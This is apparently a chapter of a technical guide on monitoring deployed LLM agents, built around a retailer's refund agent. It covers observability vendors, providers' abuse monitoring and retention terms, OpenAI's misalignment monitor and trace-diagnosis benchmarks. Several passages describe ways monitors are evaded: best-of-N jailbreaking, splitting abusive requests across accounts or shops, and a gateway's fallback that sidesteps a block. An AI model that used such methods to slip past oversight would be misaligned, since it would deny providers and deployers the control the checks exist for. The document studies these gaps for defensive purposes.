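| Platform | Collection | OpenTelemetry | Licence | Self-hosting | Live blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Application code; gateway (beta) | Accepts traces over HTTP | MIT, except enterprise modules | Yes, free | Through outside libraries |
| LangSmith | Application code; gateway (beta) | Accepts traces | Commercial | Yes, for enterprise customers | Gateway policies (beta) |
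| Arize Phoenix | Application code | Built on it | Elastic License 2.0 | Yes, free | None built in |
| Braintrust | Application code; gateway | Accepts traces | Commercial | Data storage only, for enterprise customers | Left to the application |
| Datadog | Application code | Accepts traces | Commercial | No | Separate product, AI Guard |
| Weave | Application code | Accepts traces | Apache 2.0 library, commercial service | Yes, for enterprise customers | Application waits for a score and decides |

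Apart from the Langfuse row and LangSmith's gateway, the entries describe the products as of 2025, and some will have changed since. The Elastic License lets a company read, change and run Phoenix's code but not sell it as a hosted service.

All six platforms accept OpenTelemetry data, but a retailer that switched between them would probably still have to rebuild its evaluators and alerts. Self-hosting matters more for privacy. Any customer text that the retailer captures with Datadog goes to Datadog's servers, but a retailer that hosts Langfuse or Phoenix itself can keep that text on its own servers.

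### Tracing supplied by model providers

Model providers also offer tracing, which can change which company holds which records. OpenAI released its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, in March 2025 with tracing switched on. The library records model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents, and sends them to a dashboard on OpenAI's servers. By default, these records include each tool's inputs and outputs. A retailer that built its refund agent this way would therefore give OpenAI much of its own side of the trace, such as how long the refund function took and whether it failed.

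Developers can turn the tracing off or send the spans elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't offer tracing to customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. The dashboard is a debugging tool for the developer, so OpenAI may hold these spans without checking them for wrong refunds.

With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the records go to the customer. The agent runs on a developer's own computer, and the developer's employer can switch on an OpenTelemetry export. Claude Code then sends data on sessions, costs and tool use to a server the employer chooses. The export omits the text of prompts unless the employer changes another setting. (These defaults, like those of the Agents SDK, are as of 2025.)

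### Takeovers in 2026

Larger software companies bought several of these vendors in 2026:

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16 | ClickHouse (databases) | Langfuse | Completed |
| April 9 | Cisco (networking, owner of Splunk) | Galileo (agent evaluation) | Completed |
| August 13 | Dynatrace (monitoring) | Arize, maker of Phoenix | Agreement signed |

Dynatrace (2026) valued the Arize deal at $915 million in cash and stock. According to MSSP Alert's *Dynatrace to acquire Arize in $915M AI observability deal*, the companies expected to complete it by the early part of Dynatrace's third fiscal quarter, which starts in October, if regulators approved. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk's agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026) gives the date of the Galileo announcement. Galileo's product is now called Splunk Agent Observability.

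Companies that handle telemetry or model traffic are being acquired too. Dynatrace agreed in April to buy Bindplane, whose software collects and forwards telemetry. Langfuse reports that the gateway company Portkey became part of Palo Alto Networks' security products in May.

None of these buyers is a major model provider, so the deals don't change how records are split between providers and deployers. But they could make a deployer's own records more useful. Dynatrace says it wants to connect the behaviour of AI applications with infrastructure and business processes. For the retailer, that might eventually mean having the refund agent's traces next to the delivery records that show which parcel went missing, though somebody would still have to write the check that compares them.

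When Langfuse changed hands, Clemens, Marc and Max (2026) promised in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* to keep it open source and available for self-hosting. Even if that promise were broken, the MIT licence would allow users to keep running and changing the code they already have.

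## What model providers and cloud hosts say they monitor

When OpenAI opened its first commercial API in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, its staff reviewed each product before the developer could launch it. The retailer would have had to describe its refund agent, and a reviewer could have asked why a chatbot needed to be able to pay out money. OpenAI dropped this review in March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers, and credited improvements in its automated monitoring. Developers can now normally launch a product without anyone at OpenAI reviewing it first, so OpenAI has to work out what the product does from its traffic.

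Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports a 2023 count of ten leading model developers. All ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Several companies have since described their monitoring in some detail. The descriptions below state policy, and none gives the share of abuse that the company catches.

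### Azure's process, from classifier to suspension

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft describes this sequence:

1. **Classification.** Programs called classifiers check prompts and outputs for harmful text or images, and assign a type of harm and a severity.
2. **Pattern detection.** Another system scores the customer's behaviour over time. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules).
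3. **Automated review.** Microsoft may take a sample of the flagged text and have a language model check whether the flag was right. The monitoring system doesn't store text that it reviews this way.
4. **Human review.** If the automated reviewer isn't confident enough, or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text. The employee needs a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and must be in the European Economic Area if the customer's Azure resource is there.
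5. **Action.** Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

The third step is a later addition. In an older description, Microsoft went straight from flagging to review by employees.

The conversation about the kettle would probably never get past the first two steps, so no Microsoft employee would open it.

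Some customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may not want Microsoft's staff to read their prompts, or may not have the right to allow it. They can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes human review. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate but doesn't say by how much.

### Bedrock and what reaches the model's maker

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts models from several companies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, abuse detection is fully automated, and no employee reads prompts or outputs. Classifiers label harmful content, and AWS looks for recurring behaviour in the results. AWS checks for breaches of both its own rules and the model maker's, so a retailer that uses Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock can be flagged for breaching Anthropic's policy even though its contract is with AWS.

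AWS may compile the classifier results and share them with the companies that made the models. As of early June 2026, it said it did not store prompts and outputs or share them with those companies. Anthropic might therefore have learned that a certain kind of harmful request was becoming more common on Bedrock without being able to read the requests.

That changed later in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. To use either model, customers must now choose a setting that lets AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Otherwise, Bedrock blocks the request. The terms for older models stayed the same, so a single conversation can fall under two sets of rules. If a safety classifier declines a request to Fable 5 and the customer sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS doesn't share the Opus answer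 with Anthropic.

Anthropic and AWS describe the new arrangement differently. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, whereas AWS says that it shares the data with Anthropic. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the text on Amazon's servers, but neither company confirms this. A retailer that has promised its customers that only Amazon will process their messages would need to ask whether Anthropic processes them too.

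The name of the cloud is a poor guide to who handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for each way of buying access to Claude:

| Route to Claude | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
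| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

Suppose the retailer runs its agent on an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, which does not share prompts with OpenAI. If the retailer switched to Claude in Microsoft Foundry, it could keep the same cloud account, but Anthropic would process its customers' messages.

### Retention periods and the exceptions to zero retention

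By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, outputs and classifier results. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini API gave a retention period of 55 days.

Anthropic's documentation is less consistent. In one place it states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversations by default, except those with its most capable models. But *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* mentions organisations that already retain data for 30 days, and the settings page calls 30 days "standard". A deployer that needs certainty has to check its contract.

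These periods also limit how much a provider can help with a later investigation. If the retailer discovered the $240 refund after five weeks and gave OpenAI's support staff the response id, OpenAI might already have deleted the text of the call.

Zero data retention needs the provider's approval. OpenAI offers two versions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, which both keep customer content out of the abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows features that store data for the customer's own use, while Zero Data Retention also turns off the storage option on the main endpoints. Under both, OpenAI holds the customer responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

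Monitoring continues under zero retention because the provider can run classifiers on a request while processing it. Anthropic also keeps the classifier results, so it can see, for example, that a customer's traffic set off a classifier 40 times in a week, but it can't go back and read a conversation that wasn't flagged at the time.

"Zero" also has exceptions:

- **Flagged conversations.** Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.
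- **Images of child sexual abuse.** If OpenAI's classifier detects a possible one, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every arrangement.
- **Features that need storage.** OpenAI's Conversations API holds a conversation until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's service for processing requests in batches keeps data for 29 days.

Anthropic warns its zero-retention customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features, so a developer who uses one could cause their company's prompts to be stored without seeing an error.

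### Stricter rules for the most capable models of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its "Covered Models", which at first were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now include their successors. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic says it retains text because some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier that checks one variation at a time might rate each harmless, and under zero retention nobody could compare them afterwards. According to Anthropic, its employees can't read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log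 they can't alter records each access.

Many regulated companies couldn't accept this. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and outputs on storage it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When the systems find one, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

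Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, designed with more than 100 companies. Activity data can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials, and sends any flags to the customer.

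Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. During that time, it would not have the stored records of their use that it had said it needed to detect the most serious attacks. That may be a reasonable risk with a well-known bank, but it is a large exception to a safety rule less than three months old.

The companies now have several arrangements for monitoring across requests:

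| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, flagged text only | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud host | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
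| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's storage | Customer |

OpenAI can move a customer with zero retention to Private Retention or Safety Retention for particular models with written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A customer that holds the logs also has to review the alerts, which the provider's staff would otherwise do. The alert queue "is now yours to staff", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank has a security team for this, but the arrangement is weaker where the customer is itself the abuser or where nobody reads the queue. OpenAI at least receives a signal that it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. Anthropic's announcement describes flags sent to the customer and doesn't mention a similar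 signal sent to Anthropic.

### End-user identifiers

All of the retailer's model calls arrive at the provider under the retailer's account, so if one shopper uses the agent to write phishing emails, the provider may not be able to tell her requests from anyone else's. The retailer can solve this by attaching an end-user identifier to each request, a code that stays the same across all of one shopper's requests.

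OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. In OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, it advises developers to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that turns it into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. For a visitor who hasn't logged in, the developer can send a session id instead. OpenAI can then link a person's requests without learning her name. (A plain hash of an email address isn't fully anonymous, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match.)

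OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that these codes let OpenAI block one end user rather than the deployer's whole organisation. For the retailer, this could mean that one shopper loses access to the chatbot rather than all of them. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* adds that the codes let OpenAI give more useful feedback about a violation.

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* likewise leaves the choice to the deployer and says that hashed ids help Anthropic pinpoint violations. It also advises deployers to store an id with each API call so they can find the offending text in their own systems. Without such a record, the retailer couldn't connect an id reported by the provider to a customer. Companies that use a gateway can send identifiers too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how its gateway passes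 them on to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In August 2026, Anthropic started testing a more detailed version. A deployer can register a user profile for a person or company it serves and send the profile's id with each request. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a profile can include a country, an account status, a hashed email address and a real name. Profiles could help when a deployer resells Claude to other companies, because Anthropic would otherwise see only the reseller. But Anthropic doesn't verify the details, so a dishonest deployer could invent them.

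Identifiers are also only as stable as the accounts behind them. A shopper who opens a second account with another email address gets a new identifier, and one who isn't logged in may get one just by starting a new session. Someone who spreads phishing work over twenty shops' chatbots may have twenty different identifiers, particularly if some shops hash usernames and others hash email addresses.

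### How many of the alerts are real

Serious abuse is rare compared with ordinary traffic, which makes even an accurate classifier produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles a million calls a day, of which ten are abusive. Its classifier catches 80% of the abusive calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The day's alerts are then:

- 10 × 0.8 = 8 true alerts
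- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 8 of about 1,008 alerts are real. At three minutes per alert, people would need about 50 hours to review one day's alerts.

An automated second review, like the one Microsoft added, can reduce this work. Suppose a language model rechecks every alert, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 7 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, so one in eight is real. However, the provider now catches 72% of abusive calls instead of 80%.

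Looking for patterns in each user's calls can help much more. Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 end users who make 20 each, and one person makes all ten abusive calls. The provider investigates a user only after three alerts in a day. The abuser is almost certain to trigger three. If false alarms occur at random, a harmless user has about a one in 890,000 chance of doing so, and the provider would investigate an innocent person about once every 18 days.

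In practice, false alarms cluster on certain users. A crime novelist or a security researcher may set off the same classifier all afternoon, so the true number of innocent people under investigation would be higher. An abuser can also split the ten calls among ten accounts so that no account reaches three.

The calculation also depends on end-user identifiers. The retailer has 1,000 conversations a day, with about three model calls each. If it sends no identifiers, all 3,000 calls count as one user's and produce an average of three false alarms a day. The retailer would then reach the threshold on more than half of days, even with no abusive customers. The provider would have to raise the threshold for large accounts, which would make it harder to find a shopper who sends a few abusive requests.

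### What a deployer learns when its traffic is flagged

Microsoft emails Azure customers once it has confirmed abuse. AWS may email a customer to ask how they use Bedrock, and it may suspend access if nobody answers. It sends the request to the address on the AWS account, which it asks customers to keep current and monitored. At a retailer, this might be the address of whoever opened the account years ago, and the chatbot team might not learn of the request until the chatbot stops working.

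Microsoft's promise to send an email may not cover every block. The customer with the 403 error learned of the block from the error itself, perhaps because temporary blocks come from a faster check than the process that leads to an email.

Deployers that send end-user identifiers can get more specific information. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes warning and deactivation notices for individual safety identifiers, which a deployer can route to its investigation or support team. Microsoft's Azure tools include a report that lists potentially abusive users, based on the user information the deployer sends. The deployer must connect a database to receive the results. A retailer with this report could look up a suspicious user and close the account before Microsoft acted against the retailer.

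Customers with the newest arrangements get the most information. Under Private Safety Processing, they receive full alerts, can investigate using their own records, and can show OpenAI the relevant text if they want to appeal. A small retailer on standard terms may get only a notice or an error message.

A deployer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can give the response a thumbs-down where that button is available, but OpenAI says this doesn't immediately lift checks on an account. If OpenAI keeps blocking a harmless request, the deployer should contact support with details including the exact safety message and the model. A deployer whose traces record only the error code will have to reproduce the error to get that message.

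## Which signals each party sees and who can stop the system

A company can learn about the refund agent only from the data it receives through its interfaces, and the contract limits how long the company may keep that data and who may read it. The model provider doesn't have the kettle's delivery record unless the retailer's code sends it, whatever the contract allows. The provider does receive the customer's message, so the contract's retention terms determine whether anyone there can read it later.

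### What each party could see

The table below shows how these limits apply to nine kinds of signal. The provider column covers the case where the retailer calls the provider's API directly, and the cloud host column covers the case where the retailer rents the model from a host such as Amazon Bedrock.

| Signal | Model provider | Cloud host | Deployer | Observability vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
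| Prompt and output | Yes; afterwards only if it keeps them | Yes; afterwards only if it keeps them | Yes; afterwards only if it stores them | Only if the deployer captures text |
| Hidden reasoning | Full text | Unclear; returns an encrypted copy | A summary at most | Whatever the deployer records |
| Abuse verdict | Its own | Its own | Refusals, errors, notices, some alerts | Whatever the deployer records |
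| End-user identity | A code, if the deployer sends one | A code, if the host accepts one | Account details, if the user logged in | An id, if the deployer adds one |
| Links between requests | Account, end-user code, repeated text | Account, repeated text | Session id, if its software adds one | The deployer's session id |
| What a tool did | Only what the deployer's code reports | Only what the deployer's code reports | Yes, from its own systems | The tool's span, if there is one |
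| Effects on outsiders | Only if someone reports them | Only if someone reports them | Complaints, payment disputes | No |
| Patterns across many customers | Yes, on its own API | Yes, on its own service | No | Possible on a shared service, if contracts allow |
| Silent changes to the model | Yes | The versions it installs | Model name, changes in quality | Model name and scores, if recorded |

These entries come from technical documentation and published terms, so a "yes" means that a company could see a signal, whether or not anyone looks at it. Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, list "Who monitors?" among the field's open questions.

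A deployer can miss a safety classifier's decision even when the API reports it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier on one of its newer models declines a request, the API returns an ordinary HTTP 200 response with the stop reason `refusal`. The response usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and includes a short explanation. A dashboard that counts only error codes would show the refusal as a success. The retailer's developers would have to store the category themselves, since the OpenTelemetry conventions have no field for it.

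### Hidden reasoning through the APIs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full reasoning of the models they host:

| Company | Full text | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Never | On request | When OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Anthropic | Never | On request for newer models; by default up to Claude Opus 4.6 | With every block of reasoning |
| Google | Never | On request | With every reasoning step |

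The OpenAI row is based on OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the Anthropic row on Anthropic's *Thinking*, and the Google row on Google's *Gemini thinking*. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents describe the models of late 2026. Google's document dates from June 2026, before Gemini 4.

With default settings, a retailer on a current GPT or Claude model gets no readable reasoning. A summary is also limited as evidence because Anthropic uses a different model to write it. If the refund agent confused two orders, the retailer would be reading one model's account of another model's reasoning.

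The retailer's application sends the encrypted copy back with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it so that the model can continue the conversation. The retailer's database may therefore contain the full reasoning behind the $240 refund in a form that the retailer can't read. The provider could presumably decrypt it even after deleting its own records, but Anthropic describes decryption only as a way to continue a conversation, not as a service for investigations.

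Deployers who buy the model through a cloud host also receive its reasoning in an encrypted field they can't read. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes this field for Claude on Bedrock, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes it for Gemini.

A developer might try to get around this by adding a "reasoning" field to the refund tool and telling the model to fill it in. On several newer Claude models, that can cause a refusal. Anthropic lists such fields among the common triggers and suggests asking instead for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. The retailer could require each refund call to quote the sentence in which the customer names the missing item. In the kettle case, the call would contain a sentence about a kettle and the order number of a coffee machine, and an automated evaluator could compare the two without access to the model's reasoning.

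### OpenAI's monitor for agents that stray from their instructions

The provider can read the model's full reasoning, and OpenAI uses it for monitoring that deployers can't do themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent has understood its instructions. The system covers consequential steps, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It is closer to application monitoring than to abuse monitoring, because a flag doesn't mean that anyone broke a rule.

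Imagine that the retailer asks an agent to delete some test orders, and the agent misreads the request and starts deleting real ones:

1. The model outputs a tool call, and the retailer's code deletes the first batch.
2. OpenAI's monitor, which runs alongside the conversation without holding it up, flags the reasoning or the action.
3. OpenAI blocks the conversation. The retailer's next request fails with a 403 error and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`.
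4. If the retailer has set up a webhook (a web address that receives automatic notices), OpenAI sends it the id of an alert.
5. The retailer's software uses this id to fetch the alert.

The first batch is gone by then, and the block doesn't bring it back.

According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the alert contains one of four categories, the model's name, the ids of the request and response, and whether OpenAI registered a block. It also has a "reason" field, but in OpenAI's example the reason, "Potentially unintended data access," only repeats the category, `potentially_unintended_data_access`. The field is empty for customers with zero data retention, but they lose little. With or without zero data retention, the retailer doesn't get the passage of reasoning that caused the flag, so it has to use the ids to find the action in its own traces.

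How the retailer wrote its software determines whether OpenAI can step in at all. OpenAI has two main interfaces for text, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API:

| How the application calls the model | OpenAI's monitor |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a mechanism that lets OpenAI recognise a continued conversation | Can alert and block |
| Responses API, without such a mechanism | Can alert only |
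| Chat Completions API | Doesn't run |

The mechanisms in the first row include carrying reasoning over from earlier turns. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the system as covering only the company's Astra models and mentions only the first row as monitored in the API. In some cases, a ChatGPT user can review the findings and let a paused chat continue, but an API conversation that OpenAI has stopped can't resume.

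### How the route to the model changes the table

When the retailer calls the provider directly, the provider can combine more signals than anyone else: the text, the reasoning, its own verdicts and its other customers' traffic. When the retailer uses a cloud host, the host has most of these signals instead, although some arrangements still send the text to the provider.

Under zero data retention, the provider can check each request as it arrives but largely cannot review it later. This may explain why OpenAI acts earlier with these customers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it blocks individual suspicious requests from them, in addition to the access limits that apply to everyone, and the error can arrive halfway through an answer. Zero retention also makes the deployer's own settings more important. If the retailer has left text capture off, as OpenTelemetry recommends by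 default, neither company's monitoring records contain the words that led to the refund.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the retailer runs one on its own servers, the provider's column is empty and the retailer gains most of what was in it. For example, the retailer can read the model's full reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks anyone who serves its open-weight models through a Chat Completions interface to return the raw reasoning by default, which its hosted models don't do. The model also can't change without the retailer's knowledge, because the retailer's staff install each new version.

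But the retailer would lose the only party that could compare its traffic with other companies'. It would need its own abuse classifiers, and no outside company could cut off the model if the retailer misused it.

### Four faults in the refund agent

An employee edits the agent's instructions so that it refunds a customer's most recent order. If the customer is owed a refund for the kettle but ordered the coffee machine later, the agent pays out $240. The provider receives the faulty rule with every request but has no reason to think it wrong, and OpenAI's monitor would find that the agent had followed its instructions exactly. An automated evaluator that scored the agent against the same rule would pass it too. The retailer could notice the error by comparing refunds with delivery records. Complaints would mostly reveal the cases in which a customer got too little.

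Suppose a customer tries to manipulate a retailer's agent into issuing a refund. He says his coffee machine never arrived, although the courier delivered it, and that a supervisor has already approved the refund. The retailer has the delivery record, the payment and perhaps three earlier claims from the same account. The provider might also have evidence of the contradiction, if the order lookup returned "delivered", but its abuse monitoring is designed to detect other kinds of misuse. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual end users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and its cybersecurity checks can also lead to limits on a single user. Neither covers a false claim about a parcel, so the retailer has to detect it.

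**One person who abuses many deployers.** Someone gets twenty shops' chatbots to write one phishing email each. Every shop has a single odd conversation. Say that eight of the shops call the same provider directly, seven use its model through a cloud host and five run open-weight models. The provider then has eight of the emails and the host has seven. If it takes ten similar requests for a pattern to stand out, neither company notices. (The numbers are invented.)

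An observability vendor might be better placed than either, because it would hold all twenty conversations if every shop sent captured text to its hosted service. But its job is to help each shop examine its own traces, and its contracts may well forbid it to search across shops. It also cannot block the person.

Suppose the provider releases a model update, and the retailer's agent starts picking the wrong order in 3% of refund conversations instead of 1%. With 50 refund conversations a day, the retailer goes from about 3.5 wrong refunds a week to 10.5. If it checks every refund correctly and raises an alarm at eight wrong refunds in a week, the alarm would go off in about four out of five weeks after the update and in roughly one in 40 normal weeks.

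The provider knows the date of the update but can't tell which refunds are wrong. If a thousand similar retailers use the model, the update causes about a thousand additional wrong refunds a day, and each one looks like an ordinary tool call on the provider's servers. Each retailer has evidence of its own errors but may not know that the model changed or that other companies have the same problem.

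A provider could change the software that serves a model and keep the model's name, so the name in the trace may not reveal the update. The name can also change within one conversation. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes a request to another Claude model when a safety classifier declines it. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in that conversation straight to the second model. Those responses lack the marker that showed the original switch, but they still include the name of the model that produced them.

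An agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the end-user identifier changes. If the retailer identifies guests by session and logged-in customers by a hashed email address, the agent would lose its earlier reasoning when a shopper logs in halfway through a complaint. The response includes a field with the reason for the removal, so an engineer could find the cause if the retailer's software had saved it.

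### Who can stop the agent

The powers to act are divided differently from the signals:

| Power | Model provider | Cloud host | Deployer | Observability vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Yes | Yes | Yes, before sending it | Only at a gateway it runs |
| Suspend a key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only keys for its own gateway |
| Revoke tool credentials | Only for tools it runs | Only for tools it runs | Yes | No |
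| Halt the process | Only the model's part | Yes, if the agent runs on its machines | Yes | No |
| Reverse an action | No | No | Sometimes | No |

The provider acts fastest when it refuses a single request. Cutting off a customer takes too long to stop an action such as a refund, which takes about a second. In its checks for GPT-5, OpenAI first returns errors and sends a warning email when a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If this continues, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access.

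If the retailer sends no end-user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole company's access because of one shopper's suspicious cybersecurity activity. If the retailer does send them, OpenAI can restrict only that shopper, after human review and warnings. OpenAI also says it can't currently unblock an identifier that its GPT-5 checks have blocked.

Even an immediate cut-off stops only the model. If the model's last output included five refund requests, the retailer's code may process all five before it contacts the provider again. OpenAI therefore tells deployers whose conversation it has stopped to cancel any further actions and not to retry automatically. If the retailer has set its gateway to switch providers whenever a request fails, the agent might continue with another company's model, defeating the block without anyone intending it.

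The retailer has the most direct control because it can revoke the credential that lets the agent make payments. The agent could then still answer questions about parcels, but no prompt or faulty model could make it send money. If the retailer also checks each payment before making it, it has to decide what happens when the check is unavailable. OpenAI advises deployers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to block the action when this happens. A refund tool could follow the same rule, though customers would have to wait.

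The party that sees a problem often lacks the power to fix it. If a provider's monitor finds a problem in the agent's reasoning overnight, the provider can't revoke the payment credential, so its alert is useful only if someone at the retailer is awake to act on it. After a bad update, the retailer may have the clearest evidence that refunds are going wrong, but only the provider can withdraw the update. Until it does, the retailer can return to an older version, if the provider still offers one, or turn off automatic refunds.

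Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on the action. The retailer can write off the extra $205 or ask the customer to return it. None of the parties in the table can recall a phishing email once the person who requested it has copied it out of the chat and sent it.

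## Experiments on finding failures in traces

If the retailer has stored everything it can about the $240 refund, including the text, a language model could search the record for the mistake. Researchers test how well this works by using traces whose faults they already know. Some let agents fail on their own and pay people to label the errors, while others insert the faults themselves.

### The first benchmarks, from 2025

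For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. They work at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools. Four people with experience of debugging labelled 841 errors, noting the span where each occurred and its type, such as a badly formatted tool call or an invented fact. Eight models then had to name the span and type of every error in each trace. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on getting both right.

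Length was part of the difficulty. The bug-fixing traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process the full set. Scores also fell as traces got longer. Length is less of a problem for the retailer, because the model calls in the kettle conversation contain fewer than 1,000 tokens each.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a narrower task, which is to name the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

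### Scores in 2026

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) repeated the TRAIL test with newer models. When GPT-5.4 received a whole trace at once, it did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier. The researchers, who work for the evaluation vendor Deepchecks, then used GPT-5.4 inside their company's software. It scores each span separately, for example on whether a tool call achieved its purpose, and adds a few scores for the whole run.

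| GPT-5.4 on TRAIL | Research: right span | Research: right span and type | Bug-fixing: right span | Bug-fixing: right span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Inside Deepchecks' software | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

These figures, from the vendor's test of its own product, are percentages of the errors each system reported, so missed errors don't lower them. A system that reported one obvious error per trace and missed the other four or five could score 100%. Madvil and colleagues also give a score that penalises missed errors, though it doesn't account for where in the trace the errors are. On that score the improvement was much smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 for research and from 0.50 to 0.70 for bug-fixing, where 1 is perfect.

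Scoring spans one at a time can also miss faults that scoring the whole run catches. In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but invented them. The span scores identified the invented figures and a malformed tool call, but not the poor search or the pointless repetition of failed calls. The whole-run scores identified all of these except the malformed call. Evaluators that receive single steps, as Langfuse's do, could miss the same kinds of fault as the span scores.

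Methods for finding the decisive step in a failed run have improved more slowly. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps. It found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs by hand-designed ones. The best model working alone, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%, respectively.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, TraceElephant, built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. The paper's best method found the responsible component in 66.7% of runs and the decisive step in 33.3%. It could rerun the system from a suspect step to see whether a change there would have prevented the failure. Without reruns, the decisive step was found in 30.3% of runs.

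In both cases the model also had the correct outcome of the task. Without it, the score from the trace alone fell to 26.1%. The retailer doesn't have this information until the customer or the accounts department reports the wrong refund.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The method located 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as a wrong assumption in the plan, may have no visible effect until a later step fails.

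### Disagreement over the correct answer

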